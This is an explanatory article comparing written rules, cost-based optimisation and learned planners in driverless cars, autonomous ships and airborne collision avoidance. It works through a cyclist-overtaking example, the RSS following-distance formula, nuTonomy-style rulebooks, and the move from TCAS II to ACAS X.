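# From written rules to learned decisions in civilian autonomous systems, and the aim of minimising harm and risk

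## What makes the decision in an autonomous machine

An autonomous machine is a vehicle or robot whose own software chooses its movements from moment to moment, such as a driverless taxi, a delivery drone or a ship that sails without a crew. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote rules for how such machines should behave. That has changed quickly in cars. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe more than two decades in which rule-based designs dominated, and then, by 2024–2025, a decisive turn to neural networks trained on recorded driving. A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, which a computer tunes on examples. Engineers and regulators disagree about whether the change makes the machines safer and whether anyone can still check them.

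The vocabulary is not settled. The usual reference for cars, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated and recommends "driving automation" instead. Hardly anyone who works outside standards has followed this advice.

### From sensor to steering wheel

A conventional driving system works in five steps, each using the output of the one before. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Perception software uses the data to identify objects, such as cyclists and vans, and to work out their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next several seconds. Planning software chooses a path for the vehicle, and control software converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. *End-to-End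 Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the same five steps as Nebot and Berrio Perez, and the list is close to universal.

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) divides planning into route planning (which streets to take), behaviour planning (whether to overtake or wait) and trajectory planning (the exact path and speed). The dispute over rules and learning mostly concerns the last two, which are the subject from here on. Perception still matters, because a planner cannot allow for a cyclist the cameras missed. Even a car whose planner consists entirely of written rules may well use a trained network to recognise cyclists, so "rule-based" rarely means free of machine learning.

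The decision function, or policy, is the part of an autonomous system that maps what the system senses to what it does next. The term applies regardless of how developers produce the function. In an end-to-end system, they train a single network to turn raw sensor data into a path or a control command. Planning is no longer a separate component, but the system still selects one path over others.

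### A cyclist, a van and an oncoming car

Suppose a van has double-parked on a two-lane street. A cyclist has moved out to pass it and is riding alongside at 5 metres a second. A car comes up behind at 10 metres a second. To get by, the car must cross into the opposite lane, where another car is approaching, also at 10 metres a second and now 130 metres away. Should the car pass or wait? (All the numbers in this example are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

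A written rule might be: wait unless the gap exceeds X. To set X, an engineer works out how long the manoeuvre takes. If the car must gain 30 metres on the cyclist to pull out, pass and pull in again, and is 5 metres a second faster, it needs six seconds. In that time the two cars together cover 120 metres of road. The engineer adds two seconds of margin, or another 40 metres, and sets X at 160. The actual gap is 130 metres, so the car waits. A rule-based planner is built from explicit conditions, formulas and thresholds like this one. Anyone can read the rule and see what it leaves out, such as a cyclist who wobbles or an approaching driver who speeds up, but the planner won't account for those cases until somebody adds them.

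A cost function works differently. It is a formula that gives each possible action a number for how bad it is, so that the software can pick the lowest. Here the software might compare three candidate paths:

- waiting behind the cyclist;
- passing wide, fully in the opposite lane;
- passing narrowly, close to the cyclist, which leaves more room for the oncoming car.

Scoring possible paths requires a measure of danger. Harm is the severity of injury if a given collision happens, measured here on a scale where 100 means death. Risk is the probability of the collision multiplied by the harm. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist. If passing wide carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting an oncoming car, and the harm of that crash is 40, the risk is 0.0001 × 40 = 0.004. Passing narrowly might carry the same chance of hitting the cyclist, but the harm would be 80 because the cyclist has no bodywork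 around him. The risk would then be 0.008, twice as high.

Now let the cost be the risk times some weight, plus the number of seconds lost.

| Path | Probability of collision | Harm | Risk | Seconds lost | Cost, weight 1,000 | Cost, weight 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.00002 | 5 | 0.0001 | 8 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Pass wide | 0.0001 | 40 | 0.004 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Pass narrowly | 0.0001 | 80 | 0.008 | 0 | 8 | 40 |

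The car passes wide when the weight is 1,000 and waits when it is 5,000, switching a little above 2,000. The street is the same and the software found the true minimum in both cases, so the difference comes only from the weight, which an engineer picked.

Real planners do distinguish between how likely a crash is and how bad it would be. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Hakobyan and Yang that can distinguish between two routes with similar collision probabilities when a failure on one would be more severe. The method uses a measure that concentrates on the worst outcomes, which makes it more cautious than the plain product above.

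Rules and costs are harder to separate than the example suggests. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) classes the Predictive Driver Model as a rule-based planner, although it generates candidate paths and picks one with a cost function. That seems fair, because people wrote both the method for generating candidates and the formula that ranks them. A computer can also work out the behaviour itself from a hand-built model of the world and a stated cost function. The result is optimised logic, and the main example is aircraft collision avoidance.

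The remaining way is to fit the policy to data, which gives a learned planner. Nobody writes X or needs to write a weight on risk. In imitation learning, developers gather recordings of human driving, and a training program adjusts the values inside the function (its parameters) until the output for each recorded scene is close to what the driver did. In reinforcement learning, the program adjusts them by trial and error, usually in simulation. Given the cyclist and the van, the finished function returns a path. If it was trained on recordings, the car will probably do what most of the drivers did on streets like this one, whether that was hanging back or squeezing past. An engineer who wants to know what gap the car accepts has to experiment, moving the oncoming car nearer and farther until the output switches between waiting and passing, and the answer may change with the width of the van.

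### Learned and optimised are different things

People often confuse "learned" with "optimised". "Learned" means that a function came from data or trial and error. "Optimised" means that somebody chose a quantity and a computer made it as small or as large as it could.

Much planning uses optimisation without any learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a common pairing in which motion planning finds an initial collision-free path and trajectory optimisation then refines it into a smooth one that the vehicle can physically follow. Neither step requires examples of driving. Model predictive control, which Shen and colleagues class as a classical method, doesn't require them either. At each moment, the software predicts the next stretch of the machine's motion, finds the control inputs that give the lowest cost within its safety constraints, carries out the beginning of that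 plan and starts again. People supply the costs and the settings, and Shen and colleagues name this dependence on hand-crafted costs as a weakness of the method.

Training a learned planner is also an optimisation, so in a narrow sense every learned function is optimised. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that imitation learning optimises similarity to human driving. If the training program penalises the distance in metres between the planner's path and the human's, a path half a metre closer to a cyclist than the human's receives the same penalty as one half a metre farther away, because the formula has no term for harm. Such a planner may still drive safely, because most of the people in the recordings did.

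Reinforcement learning can make harm an explicit consideration in training again. The training program tries to raise a score, called the reward. Kapse lists penalties for collisions and credit for progress towards the destination as common components of it. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that explicit safety rewards can push a system beyond human standards, particularly in rare situations where human drivers are inconsistent. They base this argument on how the training works, not on measurements, and concede that reward design and the realism of the simulator limit how much of the gain carries over to real driving.

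A claim that a vehicle "uses AI to minimise harm" could mean several things. The software may compute a risk for each path and choose the path with the lowest risk, or weigh risk against delay, as in the table. It may instead copy careful drivers without calculating risk at all. The planner may also be only partly learned. Shen and colleagues describe many designs in which a trained component supplies predictions or parameters and a classical planner still computes the path.

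Regulators do not generally require manufacturers to minimise risk. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles were adopted on 24 June 2026. The rules require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose "no unreasonable risk" (UN News, 2026). On that wording alone, a manufacturer must keep risk within a limit but has no duty to find the path with the least risk.

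### Who is watching, and where the machine may go

If the software pulls out into the 130-metre gap, the outcome depends on whether anybody is in a position to stop it. In supervised operation, a human driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full), and at Levels 1 and 2 the driver must supervise throughout. The newest supervised systems do nearly all the driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can steer, brake and handle intersections all the way to a chosen destination while the driver stays ready to take control instantly. A driver who stops paying attention still has the role of driver under the SAE standard, because it assigns roles according to the system's design rather than the driver's behaviour.

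Level 3 is an awkward middle case, in which the person in the seat need not monitor the road but must respond to a request to intervene. The system is supposed to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The whole overtaking manoeuvre in the example takes about that long.

In driverless operation, the vehicle is empty or everyone in it is a passenger. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must handle its own failures, though people may still help remotely. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. The software is still driving, and the assistant only gives advice.

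Every system below Level 5 is also limited to an operational design domain, the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as particular roads, weather or hours of the day. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on prescribed roads. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, the draft UN rules require a manufacturer to describe this domain and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The domain also matters when interpreting crash rates, because a good record on dry suburban streets is weak evidence of safety in snow.

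### Tests that answer back

A simple way for developers to test how a new planner would handle the cyclist is to play it a recording of a real drive and compare its path with the human driver's. But the recording does not respond to the planner's choices. If the planner swings out after two seconds where the human driver stayed back, the recording still shows the view from behind the bicycle a second later. The planner never has to drive from the position it would have reached, so a small error that would have grown into a large one on the road stays small in the test.

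In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a test track, the car moves as the planner steers it, and the planner must deal with what follows, such as an oncoming driver braking or a cyclist swerving. Developers use these tests as well as replays of recorded driving data. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe replaying data from a fleet of cars to rank a new model's proposed paths for safety and comfort before release. This is quick and uses data from real streets, but it cannot show what would have happened if the car had taken those paths. A closed-loop simulation can, provided that the simulated road users behave like real ones.

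### The minimal risk condition is a place to stop

A minimal risk condition is a state that designers prescribe in advance, although the name suggests the result of a calculation that finds the lowest possible risk. SAE International defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that a vehicle reaches when it cannot or should not continue its trip, to reduce the risk of a crash. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, uses nearly the same words and lists typical causes: a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, departure from the operational design domain, or a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over.

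The state can take different forms. A vehicle may leave the active traffic lanes before it halts, or stop where it is. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of such conditions for different degrees of failure, which would make little sense if the phrase meant one true minimum. The UN rules use a more modest term, "mitigated risk condition". According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, proposed guidance on those rules says the vehicle should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, but does not specify how it should get there.

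A stopped car may still be unsafe. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to amend the reporting requirements in the UN text, notes that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that reached the condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe place. A car that fails halfway through overtaking and stops in the opposite lane, with its parking brake on and hazard lights flashing, could meet the description while another car is still coming towards it.

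## The case for written rules

Under the engineer's rule for passing the cyclist, the car waits unless the oncoming car is more than 160 metres away. The rule may be bad, but anyone can read it. A cycling group could ask why the margin is two seconds rather than four. A regulator could test whether the car waits by driving another car towards it. After a crash, a court could establish whether the car broke the rule or the rule itself was wrong. The argument for written rules is that people who share a street with a driverless car should be able to read, check and contest the rules it follows, since most of them had no part in the decision to put it there. Airliners have long carried a rule-based collision-avoidance system, TCAS.

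A well-known proposal for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, partly because they doubted that test driving could ever show a car to be safe enough. They put the human record at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assumed that the public would want machines to be a thousand times better. Gathering the evidence for that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, all of which would have to be repeated if even one line of the planning software changed. Even a much weaker claim is hard to test, because a car that causes one fatal crash per million hours has a better than one-in-three chance of finishing a million test hours without any.

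### Never the cause of a crash

RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, but it can't guarantee that the car will never be in one. A car with traffic on every side can't stop a neighbour from swerving into it, and the only sure way to avoid such positions is not to drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base this aim on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others, and they reduce that duty to five common-sense rules. A car must not run into the one ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where it cannot see far, and it must avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another.

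This duty to avoid crashes that others would cause is the closest RSS comes to a general duty to reduce harm. But the car may swerve to avoid such a crash only if it still meets its obligations to every other road user.

### Forty metres or twenty-two

To turn "do not run into the car ahead" into something a computer can check, RSS defines a safe following distance, d:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

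- v is the speed of the car behind, and u the speed of the car in front.
- ρ (rho) is the response time of the car behind.
- a is the most that the car behind may accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking that it must apply afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking that it expects from the car in front.

The terms vρ and ½aρ² add up to the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The next term is its braking distance, and the subtracted term is the front car's braking distance. If the total is negative, the safe distance is zero.

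Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a at 2, b at 4 and B at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before braking and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The safe distance is therefore about 40 metres. If the rear car commits to braking at 6 instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 36.75 metres and the safe distance falls to 22 metres.

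When the gap falls below d, the rear car must keep its acceleration at or below a for the response time and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car which always does this will never hit the one in front, as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated the proof for travel along a lane in KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical arguments about moving systems.

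But the proof holds only for the chosen constants. If the front car brakes at 10 instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres rather than 25, and a car following at 40 metres that uses its full allowance will hit it. A much higher B would reduce this risk, but as B grows without limit, the safe distance in the example rises to 65 metres and the car treats everything ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this would stop traffic from flowing normally, and they want regulators to set the constants. Choosing b also involves a trade-off, because a car that relies on braking at 6 can follow more closely but can't brake that hard on ice.

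A written rule contains a choice about risk, just as the weight in a cost function does. The rule's choice is easier to dispute because anyone with a test track can measure how hard cars brake, but no instrument measures how many seconds of delay a unit of harm is worth. The proof also replaces the question of how often a car kills someone with the question of how hard drivers brake, which takes far less data to answer because braking is common and deaths are very rare. The proof covers only the car's decisions, so the formula does not protect a car that has failed to see the vehicle in front.

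RSS has a similar formula for cars heading towards each other, which applies to the cyclist example. With both cars at 10 metres a second, the same response time and acceleration, and both braking at 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 41 metres, very close to the 40-metre margin the engineer added by judgement. If the car pulls out with the oncoming car 130 metres away, it reaches the 41-metre limit about four and a half seconds into a six-second pass. Both drivers must then brake to a stop.

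How much caution is reasonable depends partly on local custom. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as distinguishing assertive driving, which a society accepts, from aggressive driving, which it does not. The paper also criticises the original proposal for giving equations of motion without stating the rules in formal logic, so nobody could derive what else the rules imply.

### Ranking the rules

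Rules can conflict with each other. A car that meets an obstacle may have to choose between hitting it and crossing a solid line. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, handled such conflicts with a ranked set of rules called a rulebook.

Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly a path breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A rule setting a speed limit of 45 km/h might measure the seconds spent above 45, so that a car that has to speed will do so briefly. A rule about harm might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a person will at least slow down. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

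In this version of the cyclist example, the oncoming car is now 200 metres away. The rulebook below has four rules, with the most important on the left, and all its figures are invented.

| Path | Metres short of a 160-metre gap | Metres short of 1.5 from the cyclist | Crosses the centre line | Seconds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | No | 8 |
| Pass wide | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Pass narrowly | 0 | 0.5 | Yes | 0 |

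Passing narrowly ranks below both alternatives because it is the only option that breaks the rule about distance from the cyclist. Waiting ranks above passing wide because the rule about the centre line outranks the rule about delay. If the engineer swaps those two rules, the car passes wide. If she leaves them unranked, the rulebook permits either path and the manufacturer may choose. With the oncoming car at 130 metres, both ways of passing break the top rule by 30 metres, so the car waits however the lower rules are ranked.

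Under a strict ranking, the danger outweighs any delay, whether the car loses eight seconds or an hour, whereas in the cost table a long enough delay would have outweighed the danger. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats the two approaches as ends of one scale, with a weighted sum being a rulebook in which every rule has equal rank.

An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows that the ranking of rules can affect the severity of a crash. They gave the planner input indicating that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were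 the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those that were somebody else's, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the wrong-way vehicle harder but was not at fault.

Censi and colleagues present this fault-first ranking as the idea behind RSS. Many people would reject it, and they can do so because it is written down. The paper proposes that countries set the priorities on safety and liability by regulation after public debate, instead of leaving them to engineers.

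### Traffic law as formulas

Traffic law already provides part of a public rulebook for cars, but legislators wrote it for people. Researchers have spent years translating it, often into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys this work and gives the simple example that if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection. Some of these logics can measure by what margin a car complies, as well as whether it does. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language built for logical deduction.

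Translating a traffic law into a formal rule requires adding details that the law leaves out. German law requires a driver to stay far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) pairs that text with a formal version that needs a braking limit for each vehicle and assumes that the one in front can brake harder. The quoted passage of the statute gives no braking limits. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns parts of the UK's Highway Code into equations and describes the results as its own numerical interpretation. When several conditions call for a longer following distance, it applies only the largest multiplier. If rain called for twice the distance and darkness for one and a half times, the car would double its distance, but another reader of the Code might multiply the two figures and triple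 it.

These choices can be hard to see once the formula is finished. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) argues that a list of formal rules written directly from the law cannot be traced back to the assumptions behind it. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends written rules as open to challenge, because a citizen who wants to challenge a figure such as "25 metres" needs to know where it came from. The remedy is to publish the reasoning along with the rule, which is tedious but possible.

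Traffic signs are easier to write rules for. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for 34 signs, starting from the Russian traffic code, each with a program that detects violations in simulation. On average, 92% of the signs had an equivalent in the other countries they checked that have signed the Vienna Convention on road signs. They left out warning signs and signs whose meaning depends on the time of day or vehicle type, so the figure covers only the simpler part of the law.

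Planners with no explicit access to these rules obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9–9.0% of tests. One of them was a simple rule-based planner for following other cars, which had no rule for the sign. The written rules also helped improve a planner that does not contain them. When Smirnova and colleagues retrained a learned planner on drives that had passed the checks, its rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%.

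According to *MakSafe* (2026), many formal versions of traffic law test a recorded path at separate moments and do not model the space that a vehicle continuously occupies. In principle, they could miss a car clipping a cyclist between two checks.

### The exception for danger at sea

Written rules can address the familiar worry that a machine will cause a disaster by following them. The international collision regulations for ships did so long before anyone thought of automating a ship's bridge. Rule 2, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, allows a vessel to depart from the rules when special circumstances make that necessary to avoid immediate danger. It also does not excuse a captain who followed the rules but neglected a precaution that ordinary seamanship required. *COLREG* (2026), the current printed edition, keeps both provisions.

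When two ships cross, one normally has to hold its course so that the other can plan around it. Bozzi (2024), in *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death*, explains that this ship may break its obligation only if doing so is a necessary and proportionate response to an immediate risk of collision. He also notes that exceptions make regulations less predictable, which is itself dangerous at sea because each captain relies on the other to do what is expected.

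A rulebook can reproduce much of this without a separate exception by ranking "do not collide" above everything else. But it doesn't reproduce proportionality, because under a strict ranking a tiny improvement on the top rule justifies any number of violations of lower rules. A maritime court would be unlikely to accept that. "Immediate danger" and "the ordinary practice of seamen" also have no thresholds. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites work that expresses marine traffic rules in temporal logic, but someone still has to decide how many metres or minutes count as immediate.

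The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has adopted a code for remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships that took effect on 1 July 2026, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships*. The code is voluntary, but ships under it must still comply with the IMO's mandatory instruments, including the collision regulations.

### Too many rules, and a car that cannot move

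Critics of written rules point first to their number. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production software, which covered a limited area of operation. They estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rarely needed ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs that might need ranking. Sorting the rules into a dozen groups, as Censi and colleagues suggest, leaves 66 pairs of groups, few enough for a committee to discuss. But *ScenicRules* (2026) argues that different driving situations need different rankings, and *An Ontology-based Approach* notes that Censi and colleagues never explained how to select a rulebook for a given situation. They also did not address computation speed, which *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) takes up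 using model predictive control.

Ranking does not prevent every conflict either. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road, with a sign ahead that restricts overtaking. The planner checks only the next few seconds and detects no violation. By the time the sign comes within that window, the car may be unable to finish the pass or drop back without breaking a rule. A ranking then identifies the least serious violation, but a planner that looked further ahead would not have needed the ranking. RSS has a different conflict at junctions. On a single road, the car can work out its obligation to each neighbour separately and apply the strictest. At a junction, its obligation to one neighbour may be to go straight on while its obligation to another is to follow a curve, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had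 to add definitions based on right of way.

A self-driving car can get stuck because it obeys every rule. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour in the Predictive Driver Model to its design. The planner fixed its possible routes at the start of the trip, could not change lanes and penalised rule violations so heavily that it would not steer around an obstacle. The paper's own rule-based planner looks for new routes at every step, including routes in the oncoming lane, and reduces the penalties for leaving its side of the road when it detects a blockage. Many supposedly hard test cases turned out to need only better lane changing. Rule 2 for ships also allows departures from the rules, but to escape danger, whereas the car departs from them to make progress.

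Ghosh and colleagues doubt that better rules will cover everything, and expect rules to fail where drivers negotiate who goes first or where social custom decides. Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards*, found a comparable limit in a much simpler simulation, in which a point had to cross a field of rotating sprinklers without getting wet. Their classical planners used search algorithms rather than sets of rules, but also depended on an explicit model of the hazards. With full visibility and sprinklers turning at a constant rate, these planners succeeded every time, while a learned planner succeeded 85.3% of the time. When the rate varied at random, the learned planner matched or slightly beat the best search algorithm and took shorter paths, but only in the kind of field it had trained on.

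Defenders of written rules have a good answer to much of this: write fewer rules. They don't need one for every farm animal if a short list of hard limits prevents the crashes that matter. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up on RSS, describes the model as originally a "safety seal" for a self-driving car's decisions, and the same kind of limits can constrain a learned planner. The list is short enough for a legislature to debate, and regulators could set its constants in public. The limits won't make the car courteous or ensure that it obeys every traffic law, and they leave most driving decisions open. They keep the car behind the cyclist while the oncoming car is 130 metres away, but once the road is clear for 200 metres they permit both waiting and passing, so something else has to choose.

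## The case for computing decisions from a stated cost

A cost function can make the choices that a short list of hard limits leaves open, and aviation has tested this idea at length. TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that regulators require on large airliners worldwide, follows hand-written rules. Its intended successor, ACAS X, uses a table that a computer calculated in advance to minimise an expected cost. The airliner version of ACAS X does the same job as TCAS II, can run on the same sensor data and gives pilots the same kinds of instruction, so researchers can compare the two ways of deciding.

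### Rules whose reasons were lost

TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) is a last resort when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It finds the distance and altitude of nearby aircraft by interrogating their transponders. If it detects a threat, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, which the pilot carries out.

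*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes how the rules work. The software first estimates the time left by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed. Two jets 10 kilometres apart and closing at 400 metres a second have 25 seconds left. If the time is below a threshold and the altitudes are too similar, the software treats the other aircraft as a threat. It then projects both paths forward, allows the pilot five seconds to react, and chooses between climbing and descending, strongly favouring the direction that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude. Finally, it picks the weakest instruction that should still leave enough vertical distance.

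That much is easy to follow, but the full set of rules is very long. Sybert Stroeve of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) examined both systems in a 2025 conference paper, *Stochastic dynamic agent-based modelling for evaluation of ACAS and DAA systems*. The volume of the standard that defines the TCAS II logic is 744 pages long. The time threshold alone varies from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude, so the two jets would count as a threat near cruising height but not yet near an airport. Other rules cover aircraft that close very slowly or will miss by a wide margin.

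By 2010, according to Kochenderfer and colleagues, nobody could still justify some of these rules. Engineers who tried to correct one part of the logic found unexpected effects in other parts. The last update, version 7.1, made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, as Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*.

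### States, actions, chances and costs

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. Its designers described the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical form for repeated decisions whose results depend partly on chance. It has four ingredients, shown here for a simplified problem that Kochenderfer and colleagues used:

- The state is a list of everything relevant about the present moment. Here it consists of the altitude difference, the time until the aircraft are closest, the vertical speed of each, and the advisory already in force, if any.
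- The actions are to give no alert, to tell the pilot to climb, or to tell the pilot to descend.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, for every state and action. The pilot takes five seconds to obey an advisory, and the other aircraft speeds up or slows down vertically at random.
- The costs are numbers attached to unwanted events, such as a near-collision or an alert.

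"Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the action, regardless of how the aircraft got there, so the state has to include the advisory in force.

TCAS II does not use such probabilities. It extends each aircraft's path in a straight line, and designers of systems like this usually make up for the resulting errors by enlarging the danger zone. The method can prevent collisions, but it also produces alerts about aircraft that would have passed safely.

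Reinforcement learning is often used for the same kind of problem, and Stroeve groups the method behind ACAS X with it. But people supplied the transition probabilities for ACAS X, so it did not have to learn by trial and error.

### A hundred alerts for one near-collision

*Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview*, a set of FAA slides (Castle, 2014), gives illustrative costs. A near-collision, in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, costs 1, and an alert costs 0.01. Reversing an advisory, for example from climb to descend, costs another 0.01, and strengthening one costs 0.009. The slides write these costs as negative rewards, which is equivalent.

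Suppose another aircraft is climbing towards an airliner's altitude. It will probably level off in time, but it might not. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the system has only one chance to alert, and that the probability of a near-collision is 0.016 if it does not alert and 0.001 if it does. Not alerting has an expected cost of 0.016. Alerting has an expected cost of 0.011, which is 0.01 for the alert plus 0.001 for the remaining risk of a near-collision, so the system alerts.

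More generally, the system alerts only when doing so cuts the probability of a near-collision by more than 0.01. If the probability were only 0.008, the system would not alert even if an alert were certain to work. In the cost function, avoiding one near-collision is worth a hundred alerts. Somebody chose that ratio, just as somebody chose the weight on risk in the cyclist example. If avoiding one near-collision were worth a thousand alerts, the system would also alert when the probability was 0.008, provided that the alert cut that probability by more than an eighth.

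These costs also don't depend on how many people are on board. Every near-collision has a cost of 1, whether it involves two full airliners or two cargo planes, so the logic balances the probability of near-collisions against alerts and does not measure harm. This is easier to defend in the air than on a street, where a cost function may also have to divide risk between a cyclist and a van driver.

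### The option to wait

A real system decides again every second, so it can hold off now and still alert later. The next version of the example uses invented probabilities. The other aircraft has a 98% chance of levelling off and a 2% chance of continuing to climb. If it keeps climbing, the probability of a near-collision is 0.8 without any alert, 0.05 after an early alert and 0.1 after an alert ten seconds later.

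| Plan | Cost if it levels off (98%) | Cost if it keeps climbing (2%) | Expected cost | Probability of near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0 | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Alert now | 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Wait ten seconds, then alert if necessary | 0 | 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 | 0.0022 | 0.002 |

Waiting now has by far the lowest cost of any plan. It doubles the probability of a near-collision compared with alerting at once, but it avoids the alert in 98 cases out of 100. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the cost assigned to an alert. If that cost were less than about 0.001, the system would alert immediately.

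The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses this reasoning for any number of steps:

V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

- V(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards.
- c(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

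The equation defines the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that may follow it, so dynamic programming starts at the end and works backwards. At the moment of closest approach, V is 1 if the aircraft are too close and 0 if they are not. The computer uses those values to find the best action one second earlier, then two seconds earlier, and so on. In the example, it solves the later decision first and finds that alerting (0.11) is better than silence (0.80) if the aircraft is still climbing. It then uses 0.11 as the value of that state to choose the current action.

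### From the table to the cockpit

The computer does all this long before the flight and stores the expected cost of each action in each state. Castle's slides put the number of states at roughly ten million. In flight, the software estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft once a second. Because the measurements are imperfect, it keeps several possible states, weighted by likelihood. It then looks up the costs and chooses the action with the lowest cost. In one example in the slides, the costs are 0.8 for no alert, 0.9 for descending, 0.2 for climbing and 0.1 for levelling off, so the software instructs the pilot to level off.

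The software on board supplements the table with "online" costs, such as penalties for changing an advisory and a block on telling a pilot to descend when close to the ground. It also applies coordination rules so that two aircraft do not both climb. Engineers wrote all of these by hand. According to Stroeve, the published standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, contains 362 algorithms in 489 pages. ACAS X now uses optimised logic for the central choice between advisories, but a great deal of rule-based software still surrounds that logic.

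### Nine rounds of tuning

The best-known figures for ACAS X come from simulations of an early version. Holland and colleagues used nine months of US radar data to build a model of how aircraft come into conflict, generated millions of encounters from it, and tested both TCAS and ACAS X on them. They measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, so for every 1,000 near-collisions that would happen without either system, 36 would happen with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X, including those that the advisories cause.

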